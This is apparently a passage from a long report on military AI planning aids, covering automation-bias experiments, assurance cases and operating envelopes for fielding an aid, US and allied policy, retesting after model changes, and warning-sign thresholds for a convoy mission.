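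The aid's model of the world was incomplete because it treated weather forecasts as certain. This made no real difference in the first case, a flight from Portland with a line of storms ahead, where every route the pilots chose was acceptable. In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the aid automatically suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown together, and a route to the west was better.

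| Number of pilots, out of ten | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a route | Got a route at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland: flew the route the aid favoured | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Portland: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| San Antonio: worked out more than one broad option | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| San Antonio: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The Portland result is very unlikely to be luck. Six of the ten pilots who drew their own routes stayed farther from the storm than the aid's route did, and Layton and colleagues could explain why from what the pilots said aloud as they worked. Drawing a route one leg at a time made them zoom in on the point where it turned close to the storm and ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished line on a national map and saw nothing wrong with it.

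The San Antonio result is less certain. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That is accurate, but it means four pilots against one. If five of the 20 pilots would have flown east with either version, assigning the pilots to two groups at random would still put four or more of those five in the automatic group about 15 percent of the time.

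Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out alternatives in detail, so they were not lazy. But several planned the western route and rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence in its last third. They then went back to the aid's route without asking how reliable the forecast around it was. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

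The study was then repeated with 27 airline dispatchers. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reports on both groups and concludes that an early suggestion from the computer affects how people assess the situation as well as how they judge the options.

Pilots also chose some poor routes without the suggestions. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind map. In the San Antonio case, one pilot flew round the eastern side of the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

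### Who defers to the machine

Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence batteries contributed to three deaths. The causes included an error in an automated aid and a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

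Horowitz and Kahn tested deference on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or from a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure deference rather than error.

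Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. If planning works the same way, officers who have never planned without an aid will be less able to question its suggestions.

Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model in four planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025) found in *Human-Machine Planning* that the students used it mostly during mission analysis and mostly outside their own specialities. One artillery officer was much keener to use it when an exercise made him a logistics planner. This is a reasonable way to learn the basics of someone else's job, but it means the model's answers go to the people least able to see what is missing, during the step in which the staff lists its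 assumptions.

Military training may help people reject wrong AI advice. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, knowledge of AI and similar factors. As a share of all trials in those rounds, including the roughly half in which the advice was correct, the rates were 3.9 and 9 percent.

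Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as aversion to algorithms. That figure probably overstates the aversion. The number of trials analyzed is close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice while the public scored 52 percent, about the same as chance. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Giving weight to testing is sensible when the test resembles the task, but an approved planning aid will still be labeled as extensively tested in situations its testers never tried.

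### Working practices

Framing the problem before asking the aid has the strongest evidence behind it, from the anchoring experiment and from the pilots who drew their own routes. For the supply mission, the staff could spend the first half hour writing down what must be true for the trucks to arrive, what the raiders could do to prevent that and what would count as failure, and save that page before anyone opens the aid. The page should list conditions rather than a plan, because people also anchor on their own first plans. The one pilot who arrived at the poor eastern route by drawing it himself worked leg by leg, each time picking the next point that looked farther from trouble, and never compared east with west. Chapa and Cantu advise planners to compare their own analysis with the AI's in every phase, which planners can do only if they have written their own.

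The staff can then ask for several plans built on conflicting views of the problem. They might write in one request that the raiders want the cargo, in another that the raiders can strike any part of the road, and in a third that the commander can't accept even one burnt truck on television. Each request needs its own session, so that one answer doesn't shape the next. If all three plans call for one large convoy, the aid may not be adapting its plans to the problem described.

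Layton and colleagues proposed a version of this for pilots, with the computer showing the best route on each side of a storm. They called the benefit speculative and warned that pilots might fixate on whatever set of routes the computer offered. Their San Antonio case gives another reason for caution, since nearly everyone in the automatic group looked at alternatives and four still chose badly. Those pilots did not ask the same questions about every plan. A staff that rejects four small convoys because riflemen could overwhelm them should have to write down, on the same sheet, what drones would do to a single large one.

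There is less evidence for assigning someone to attack the assumptions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best remedies for automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Layton and colleagues suggested that flight crews and dispatchers check each other's routes, but didn't test the idea. None of these experiments put a designated critic on a military staff.

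Whether a critic is worth having probably depends on the details of the job. The critic should read the intelligence before seeing the plan, or she will anchor on it like everybody else. She also needs a written answer to each objection before the commander approves anything. Nobody had to answer the objection raised by General Prételat's 1938 exercise on the Ardennes. Wilcox and Metcalf add a test that needs no extra resources, which is that an officer, not the machine, briefs the plan and takes responsibility for the consequences. If the officers begin to lose their understanding of the plan, Wilcox and Metcalf want the staff to stop using the aid until the officers understand what they are proposing.

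The last practice is to train with aids that fail. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to break models in training before relying on them in operations. An instructor could take matched pairs that the testers no longer use, mix altered scenarios with ordinary ones, and tell the staff that some of the aid's plans are unsound, but not which.

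Planting faults also gives the commander an estimate of how often the staff catches them, which is otherwise a guess. A staff that catches 16 of 20 planted faults has caught 80 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. The rate will probably be lower in service, where nobody has announced that faults are coming. The instructor should also count the sound plans the staff rejects. In DASH-3 the best tool produced valid plans far more often than people did, so a staff that learned only to reject plans would sometimes replace a good plan with a worse one.

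A short course may not be enough. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI deferred to it more than people with almost none. The survey compared different people instead of following the same people through training, so it can't show that a one-day introduction makes officers more credulous. But the result is a good reason to measure the catch rate before and after the course.

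### Time saved, and staffs without AI

Supporters of planning aids can reply that the aids will save enough time for all this criticism. The 101st Airborne brigade did use some of the hours its tools saved for wargaming. An essay from Perry World House, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes users who hand the detail to AI and spend more time on higher-level choices, though it says this would happen "in a perfect world".

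AI can also make rehearsal easier to arrange. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a two-week exercise at the US Army's staff college in which 61 students played a division staff. One medical officer used a language model to play the corps headquarters above them. The model produced daily reports and complications, such as a mass migration that caused civil unrest in the division's rear area. A battalion could practise the same way in its own barracks, without waiting for a real headquarters to be free. This kind of exercise would suit training with planted faults well.

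The same exercise shows that longer documents can use up the saved time. Intelligence and executive summaries had rarely run past three pages in earlier years, but they averaged 20 pages with the model's help. At two minutes a page, that is 40 minutes of reading, when it was usually six or less before. He et al. also found that involving people in planning and execution increased their mental workload. So the reply is right about what is possible, but a commander has to reserve the time. If the aid saves the supply staff two of their six hours, she can give the critic one of those two hours and refuse to look at a comparison table until it is up.

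Supporters can also fairly point out that staffs anchor on doctrine without any AI. The Israeli officer who said that surprised commanders carry out the plans they already have was talking about 1973, and Lafontaine waited for permission without any software telling him to. It would therefore be wrong to compare a staff that uses an aid with an imaginary staff that questions everything.

But people working separately don't all anchor on the same thing. In the Portland storm case, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer flew the same one, while those who drew their own chose a wider range of routes. In the San Antonio case, the hand-drawn routes were again much more varied, and some were poor. Staffs that plan by hand will make different mistakes, and one brigade may survive to warn the next. If every brigade accepts the same aid's convoy plan on the same night, raiders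 who work out how to beat it can use the same method against all of them.

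## Deciding whether the aid is fit to field

Someone has to approve the aid before it goes to every brigade. That person has usually not watched the tests and won't be in the headquarters when the aid writes a bad plan. She can judge the aid from an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Companies that run oil platforms, railways and aircraft have written such cases for decades.

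A poor case can do harm. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people aboard. Engineers had recently written a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that they had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft and had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years. The writers of a planning aid's case can make the same mistake if they start by assuming that approved doctrine works.

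### What goes into the case

The case for fielding the aid begins with a claim that a test could contradict, such as "At least three in four of its supply plans would work when these conditions hold." "The aid supports sound decisions" is too vague to test.

These conditions make up the operating envelope, the stated range of tasks and circumstances for which there is evidence that the aid is fit. US policy already applies this idea to weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) includes a principle that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that testing should cover those uses.

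Engineers usually describe an envelope in physical terms, such as speed, weather and terrain. An aid that draws on doctrine also needs a line for each condition the doctrine depends on, so its developers should copy the rows of the assumption table into the envelope. In the supply mission, the gorge, the trucks and the task stayed the same when the raiders bought drones, so an envelope that listed only terrain and vehicle numbers would have covered the mission both before and after the purchase.

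The case next gives the test results, including the failures, and lists what nobody has tested. It then states the fallback, which is what the staff will do when the aid is outside its envelope, and the events that force a new review. The writers can adapt those events from the Department of Defense's rules on autonomous weapons, which require a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the old approval. Changes in enemy countermeasures matter most for doctrine. When the raiders buy drones, the approval should lapse for missions on that road, even though the software has not changed.

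### A short case for a brigade aid

Suppose a brigade wants an aid to propose supply and road movements, and that the aid and the staff got the same results as in the earlier examples of matched pairs and planted faults. The 40 pairs cover eight assumptions, with five pairs on each. The claims might read:

> When every assumption on the attached list holds, at least 78 percent of the aid's plans are adequate. When a listed assumption is false and the staff's reports contain a sign of it, the aid points out the sign in at least 63 percent of cases, but as few as 40 percent of its plans may be adequate. We do not claim that the aid can plan in these situations. If anyone finds a listed assumption false, or nobody can establish that it is true, the staff writes its own plan. We have no evidence about the aid's plans when an assumption missing from the list is false. Such situations will occur,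 so for every mission the commander names an officer to look for them.

The rest fits in a table.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Envelope | Road movements of up to 60 vehicles over 100 km; enemy weapons reach no farther than the escorts can cover; intelligence less than 12 hours old; one named version of the model and of the doctrine library |
| Evidence | 40 matched pairs; false alarms in 6 of 40 ordinary versions; 16 of 20 planted faults caught |
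| Known gaps | Three of the eleven listed assumptions untested; no enemy with unexpected aims; no mission in which the meaning of success changes; no trial with a poor network |
| Fallback | The staff plans by hand, starting no later than a time the commander sets for each mission |
| Owner | A named officer who receives every fault report and can withdraw the aid |
| New review | Change of model, supplier, doctrine or data feed; a new enemy weapon or method; any failed plan that the envelope should have covered |

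The percentages in the claims are lower than the test scores because 40 pairs is a small sample. The aid scored 90 percent in the ordinary versions, but an aid with a true rate of 79 percent would do at least that well about one time in twenty. In the altered versions, the same reasoning lowers the share of adequate plans from 55 percent to 41 and the share of signs noticed from 78 percent to 64. The claims round all three lower figures down. Even these figures are somewhat high, because they treat the five pairs on each assumption as independent trials.

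The approver also needs to know how often the staff would accept an inadequate plan. In the altered versions, 45 percent of the plans were inadequate. If the staff catches 80 percent of those, it accepts an inadequate plan in 9 percent of novel missions (0.45 × 0.20). But the test results are also consistent with an aid that fails in 59 percent of novel missions and a staff that catches only 56 percent of the failures. In that case, the staff would accept an inadequate plan in 26 percent of novel missions (0.59 × 0.44). Taking the worst plausible value for both rates is pessimistic, though the staff probably catches fewer inadequate plans in service than in an announced exercise.

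A vendor will probably want to delete the third claim, which is an admission of ignorance and has no number in it. The approver should insist on keeping it because, without it, readers of the case may assume that 40 successful tests have covered everything.

### Monitors, and why a plan has no safe stop

Engineers of automated vehicles supplement approval with a runtime monitor, a simpler program that checks whether the conditions the main system was approved for still hold while it runs, and switches to a fallback when they don't. If thick snow blocks a self-driving car's sensors, the car can slow down and stop at the side of the road, a state engineers call a minimal risk condition. This works because the monitor is simple enough to test thoroughly and because stopping is nearly always less dangerous than continuing to drive without working sensors.

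Autonomous weapons can also stop, and their designers know what stopping consists of. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, the Department of Defense wants it to end the engagement or ask the operator before continuing. The target may then escape or shoot back. The glossary of the department's directive allows for this by explaining that minimising failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets".

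Planning aids can use the monitoring half of this arrangement. Before the aid proposes a convoy, ordinary software can check that the intelligence is fresh, that the aid is approved for the task, and that nobody has marked a listed assumption as false. The software should treat "unknown" differently from "true". If nobody has looked for drones, it should send a question to the intelligence section instead of letting the aid produce a plan. Like the validators that testers use, the software can check only conditions that somebody has written down.

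A staff can switch off the aid in a second, but finding a fallback is much harder. The garrison in the hill town still has only four days of food, and doing nothing may be the worst course of action. Staffs in doubt normally fall back on doctrine, but that doesn't help when the doctrine itself doesn't fit. Reverting to an earlier version of the aid wouldn't help either, because it would contain the same convoy rule.

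That leaves planning by hand, which takes longer. Suppose the staff needs six hours to write a plan, the units need eight to prepare and the movement takes ten. If the stores are due at hour 72, the staff must start planning by hour 48. If the warning comes after that, planning by hand can't get the stores there on time. The staff should calculate this deadline for each mission, because it depends on the distance and the load as well as the staff.

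A holding action can give the staff time to replan. The two helicopters can deliver 40 tonnes a day while the commander keeps the trucks dispersed around the port. Neither step commits her to a convoy, and she can reverse both. But she has to check the holding action against the same list of assumptions, since drones that can find a truck column may also find a landing site.

Hand planning also works as a fallback only if officers can still do it. A brigade that has used the aid for every movement for two years may have lost the skill, so the approver should ask when the staff last planned without the aid and how long it took.

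### What four proposals would add

CSET addresses commanders who already have a decision aid. It advises them to

- set the time, place and context in which people may use it,
- train its operators and, for lethal operations, examine them,
- recertify units regularly,
- appoint a responsible AI officer in the unit,
- record faults and user mistakes, as the services already do with accidents.

The first of these gives a commander limits she can tighten as the risk changes. The last would be a good source of new rows for the assumption table if someone investigates whether each failure involved a false assumption. Recertification is less useful against this risk if it follows a fixed schedule, because a unit that recertified in May could be using an unfit aid in June if the enemy has bought new equipment.

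Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways wrote *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo aimed at the Pentagon, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The memo describes the convoy problem almost exactly: developers who reward an aid for decisions "coherent with existing doctrine" may get one that performs poorly against irregular tactics. It recommends that the Pentagon establish human accountability for decision aids, fund research on their reliability and security, set standards for buying them, and train operators, commanders and technical staff in how the aids fail.

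Rosen and Anderson-Samways's detailed proposals concern targets more than plans. They want one named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and operators to review every AI-generated target at each stage. A plan to send forty trucks through a gorge contains no target, so these measures would not cover it. They also want to test how faithfully an aid follows its operators' intent. The convoy aid would pass, since the officers intended to follow doctrine and the aid did so. Their proposal to stress-test aids in simulated "military ranges" would do more to expose the problem, if the ranges include scenarios that break the doctrine's assumptions.

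The memo also calls for readable records of an aid's reasoning. These would help an investigator afterwards more than they would help the staff beforehand, because a faithful record of the convoy plan would include the threat of ambush and the rule on escorts, and an officer would have to notice that any mention of the drones was missing.

Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College asks in *Fighting with Data* (2026) what could justify trusting a plan. A soldier can look at a picture to check whether software has identified a tank correctly, but nobody can tell whether a plan will work by looking at it. The result doesn't show whether the plan was good either, because a plan that failed may have been the best one available, and one that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff therefore thinks a record of past reliability isn't enough, and proposes judging how well the whole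 arrangement of people, software and data fits its environment. He distinguishes three kinds of fit.

| Kind of fit | What it concerns | In the supply mission |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Whether the system makes the situation more intelligible | The picture shows how far the drones can reach, not just how many raiders there are |
| Inferential | Whether it helps people form plausible explanations | Someone, or the software, suggests that the raiders bought explosive drones to attack the whole column |
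| Adaptive | Whether decisions improve through feedback | After the first loss, the next plan is different |

This emphasis suits a doctrine-based aid, which can lose its fit when the enemy changes even though nobody has touched the software. His argument against track records, though, applies more to single plans than to tests. One failed convoy may be bad luck, but it is hard to explain 18 inadequate plans in 40 altered scenarios as bad luck when there were only four in the ordinary versions. In war, feedback on adaptive fit comes from losses such as burnt trucks, so a force should measure it in exercises first.

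Researchers at the University of York have explained in the most detail how to build the argument. AMLAS, their 2021 guide to machine-learned components, takes developers from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, with an argument and evidence at each stage. SACE, their 2022 guide, covers whole autonomous systems in complex environments. Its users define the operating context and look for hazardous scenarios inside it. In a separate stage, they show what the system will do when it leaves that context. This stage is the part of the four proposals closest to the second claim in the brigade's case.

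York's methods fit some planning aids better than others. The developers of a truck-route optimiser can write down its requirements and check them. The buyer of a commercial language model usually can't see its training data, so much of the evidence that AMLAS calls for is unavailable. The buyer can still use the later stages, because they depend on testing the finished aid in its setting.

### The American rules

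Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A buyer should check the Pentagon's directives website before relying on the 2023 version, because President Trump ordered a rewrite that was due by about 3 September 2026.

The 2023 version covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has chosen. Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases. The policy excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover the convoy aid.

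Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive doesn't cover decision aids, even those that recommend targets. The directive's glossary makes the boundary a little less clear, because it counts cueing and prioritising targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. Software that ranks targets might therefore be covered when it is part of a missile launcher but not when it runs on a staff officer's laptop. Even as part of the launcher, it would not need the senior review, which doesn't apply to weapons that are only semi-autonomous.

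*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes extending the definition to software that selects targets and directs forces. That would cover much more of the targeting process, but only where the software acts without further human intervention. The definition would still exclude an aid whose plans a commander approves, however rarely she rejects one.

A broader rule does cover planning aids. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", and steerability means that people can shape the system to pursue given objectives. An aid that applies the convoy rule correctly every time could satisfy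 both definitions.

Robustness is the most demanding criterion. The memorandum defines it as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A matched-pair test can show this, but a test confined to the intended conditions can't. The White House sets no minimum level, so a supplier could call its aid robust after showing any performance above zero outside those conditions. The approver therefore has to set the minimum.

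The memorandum also ordered the director of national intelligence and the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to produce standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI within 120 days, by about 3 October. Publication depends on a review and on classification, so outsiders may never see parts of the methods. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, complain that the White House named no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it. They are right about the money but a little harsh about responsibility, since the memorandum tells named officials to write the assurance strategy and the test methods, though it doesn't specify who must test a particular aid.

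By contrast, the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most advanced available, within 30 days of release and leaves guidance on how to do so for later, according to Kane and Chaudhry. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are in statute. Kane and Chaudhry write that NSPM-11 repeats the 30-day deadline. The public text of NSPM-11 calls for the "rapid onboarding" of models but contains no such deadline, although it also provides for a classified annex.

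In December 2024 the Pentagon's office for operational testing issued Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its scope isn't limited to weapons, so it is a better starting point than Directive 3000.09 for testing a planning aid. The manual is department policy, which is the kind of requirement the Board can waive. The Board can't waive statutes such as the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which provides for a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.

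Congress may go further. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the Senate's draft of the next defence bill included a ban on using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. This ban would apply to some planning aids, but not to the supply mission, which involves no attack. Even if it did apply, a commander who read and signed the convoy plan would arguably have met the standard.

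### Britain and NATO

In Britain, Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI in defence, governs the Ministry of Defence's use of AI in general, so it covers a planning aid. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, the November 2024 version of the publication sets the standard as "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's wider policy refers to human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which date from October 2021 and were revised in July 2024, call for appropriate levels of judgment and care and for clear human responsibility.

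All these standards, like the American one, depend on the word "appropriate". That wording is reasonable because a staff needs to check an attack order more closely than a fuel estimate. But none of the standards specifies how much oversight is enough for a given aid. The brigade's case uses a measured catch rate to show this, and an approver could ask for one under any of these standards.

### Who answers for the aid

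NSPM-11 keeps commanders and agency heads accountable at every level, relying on the chain of command rather than outside regulators. Nguyen and Horowitz, who assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, are both former insiders.

A brigade commander can be held responsible for approving the plan, but someone else has to be responsible for the aid, because she didn't choose the model, write its instructions or pick the manuals in its library.

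That person can be hard to find. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, that the Pentagon's AI office has become the Super Intelligence Office and has removed all but its top two officials from its website. Its spokespeople declined to confirm who directs the Maven Smart System. The department may well know who is in charge and not want to tell reporters, but a brigade that finds a fault on a Saturday night still needs a name and a telephone number, so the case includes a line naming an owner.

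### The case for speed and the case for longer testing

CSIS argues for speed on the grounds that forces learn by using AI. Russia is already using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learns from every engagement, while a force that only deliberates learns nothing. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, and grew one application at a time as soldiers asked for more. Nobody could have written its full requirements in advance. CSIS wants American forces to experiment with AI in their own exercises now, with systematic evaluation, so its argument supports early use more than skipping tests.

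Delay also carries a safety risk. Within a single year, models have become much better at learning unfamiliar rules, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. If a brigade keeps a thoroughly tested model for two years, that model may miss broken assumptions that its successor would catch.

In a letter to the Pentagon a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how a new Directive 3000.09 might add to the risks for American troops. He also warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace abroad after incidents, which would give enemies a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing such incidents. His letter mainly concerns weapons, but the point about manipulation also applies to planning aids. For example, raiders who know the convoy rule can stage two small ambushes to prompt a convoy.

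Kane and Chaudhry want wide adoption of AI, and they argue for more evaluation. They think the Pentagon was right to remove old barriers. But they write that if nobody has identified where a model fails, its operators learn not to trust it and stop using it. They also report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so ordering people to move faster isn't enough by itself.

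Whether to field an imperfect aid depends partly on how often the staff will meet novel scenarios. Suppose that in ordinary missions a staff working alone adopts an unsound plan 20 percent of the time, and with the aid only 12 percent. In novel scenarios it does so 45 percent of the time alone and 65 percent with the aid. If *s* is the share of novel missions, the aid does as much good as harm when

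*8 × (1 − s) = 20 × s*

which gives an *s* of about 0.29. Below that share the brigade has fewer unsound plans with the aid, and above it the brigade is better off without. These numbers are invented, but a force could measure all four rates by giving the matched pairs to staffs with and without the aid.

The share is harder to estimate and will vary. It is probably low in a long, static campaign and high in the first weeks of a war against an enemy who has prepared surprises. The calculation also leaves out the extra harm done when many brigades' plans fail in the same way, so a cautious commander would set the limit well below 29 percent.

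An approver can clear the aid for some tasks before others. She can let staffs use it next month to draft orders and extract facts, but hold back its proposals for manoeuvre until the matched pairs are done. This gives those who favour fielding the aid quickly most of the experience they want.

### What to retest when the model or supplier changes

The Pentagon can now switch models more easily, and its reasons for doing so are not always technical. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the department began requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to drop limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Kane and Chaudhry report that the number of frontier suppliers cleared for the department's most highly classified networks rose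 from one to eight on 1 May 2026.

Using several suppliers protects a force if it loses one of them. But two models that look equally good in ordinary situations can perform very differently when an assumption fails, as GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 did on the altered command-line tasks. For the purposes of the case, an aid with a new model is therefore a new aid, even if the screen looks the same.

Not all the old work is lost, because much of it concerns the doctrine and the enemy and not the model.

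| What changed | Retest or redo | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or supplier | All scores for plans, noticing and false alarms; the staff's catch rate; behaviour of content filters | Assumption table, hidden scenarios, planners' lists of what an adequate plan must achieve |
| Instructions or standing rules | The matched pairs, and any task the new wording mentions | Results for tasks that don't use those instructions |
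| Edition of doctrine | Assumption rows and pairs for the changed rules; whether the search finds the new passages | Pairs for unchanged rules, after a spot check |
| Data feed | Whether signs of broken assumptions still reach the aid, and how quickly | Tests that supply all the facts directly |
| Enemy weapon or method | The envelope, and new pairs for the affected rules | Results for rules that don't depend on it |

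The staff's catch rate is easy to overlook when the model changes, since the officers are the same as before. But they have learned to check for the old model's frequent mistakes, such as wrong movement times. The new model may calculate times perfectly but leave out half of the intelligence summary, and the staff will need a new exercise with planted faults to find that out.

A new model can also have a higher total and still fail where the old one succeeded. Suppose it writes 25 adequate plans in the altered versions, where the old one wrote 22. It passes eight pairs that the old model failed, and fails five that the old model passed. Luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time, so the test is not good evidence of improvement. The testers should read the five new failures. If all five involve the same broken assumption, the approver should take that condition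 out of the envelope until someone has found the cause.

The 30-day target leaves time for this if the scenarios are ready beforehand. Forty pairs produce 80 plans. If three planners each spend half an hour on every plan, marking takes 120 hours, or a working week each. Even if all eight suppliers released three models a year and the force retested the aid on every one, marking would take 2,880 hours a year, less than the working time of two full-time planners. Writing new scenarios and running the staff exercise would add to that, but the total is small compared with the cost of a platform with more than 100,000 users.

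At the same rate, marking the roughly 300 trials needed to bring the limit on ordinary failures down to 1 percent would take 450 hours. Three planners would need nearly four weeks, almost the whole month. A force could run the matched pairs before fielding the aid and collect the larger sample during restricted use.

Suppliers can alter a commercial model without telling its users. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The contract for a planning aid should define "materially" to include any change to the model, its safety filters or its hidden instructions, because a supplier may regard changes to the filters or instructions as routine maintenance.

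The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which could take away an aid's model at short notice. It permits exceptions of up to a year on grounds that include test and evaluation arrangements. A force that loses a supplier this way should ask for an exception, so that it can run the old and new models on the same missions while the staff uses only the old model's plans. It would be better still to put a second supplier's model through the matched pairs before anyone needs it.

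## Checking the plan during operations: the Iran war of 2026

An approved aid will eventually produce a plan that rests on a false assumption, and sometimes a careful staff will accept it. The units may then carry out the order in full, and headquarters will get reports that tasks are complete. The staff needs some way besides these reports to notice that the plan isn't working while there is still time to change it.

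### What was done and what changed

A *measure of performance* records whether the force did what it planned to do, while a *measure of effectiveness* records whether the situation changed as the commander intended. The CIMIC Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited centre for civil-military cooperation, describes effectiveness as being on track to reach the intended state "within the planned timescale". In a teaching example from the lecture notes *Assessment, Monitoring, and Evaluation*, the number of classes held each day measures performance, and whether students can use the skill afterwards measures effectiveness.

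In the supply mission, performance is whether the trucks leave on time, keep their spacing and have escorts in the right places. Effectiveness is how many days of food the hill town has.

Whether a result counts as a completed task or an effect depends on the objective. Destroying a sea mine is an effect of an air strike, but for a commander who wants merchant ships to use a strait again, it is only a completed task. The U.S. Air Force's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2020), a manual shared by the American services, dropped its detailed discussion of the two measures because both are "types of indicators". That is true, but a staff that treats them alike can easily fill a report with whichever kind is easier to count.

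AI greatly reduces the work needed to measure performance. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, built about 33 apps in the first two weeks of the Iran war. One app summarised the previous day's movements, including how many were late, in about 15 seconds. The same job used to take four or five people several hours. Lateness is a sensible measure for a transport command, but it can't show whether the campaign was succeeding. Another app searched State Department cables for news about bases and overflight rights. That comes closer to checking an assumption, since an airlift plan fails if a country on the route closes its airspace.

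### Warning signs and the authority to stop

A warning sign is an observation that the staff has agreed in advance would mean the plan is failing. Each sign needs a numerical threshold, someone to watch for it and a consequence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Commander's Handbook* on assessment includes a step for setting the thresholds. Suppose the garrison in the hill town also needs ten trucks of supplies every night for two weeks.

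| Warning sign | Who watches | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones over the trucks | Convoy commander | One armed drone, or any drone that follows for ten minutes | The trucks scatter and leave the road, without asking permission |
| Trucks lost in one night | Operations officer | Four of ten | No more runs until the staff has a new plan |
| Food left in the town | Supply officer | Two days | The helicopters carry only food |

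The limit of four trucks is a compromise between stopping needlessly and stopping too late. If the plan is sound and each truck has a 10 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing four or more in a night is about 1.3 percent. Over 14 nights, the chance of at least one needless stop is about 17 percent. A limit of three trucks would raise that to about 64 percent. If drones push the chance of losing each truck to 40 percent, the four-truck limit has a 62 percent chance of ending the runs after the first night and an 85 percent chance of ending them by the second. These figures treat the losses as independent, but ambushes destroy trucks in clusters, so a real staff should expect more needless stops.

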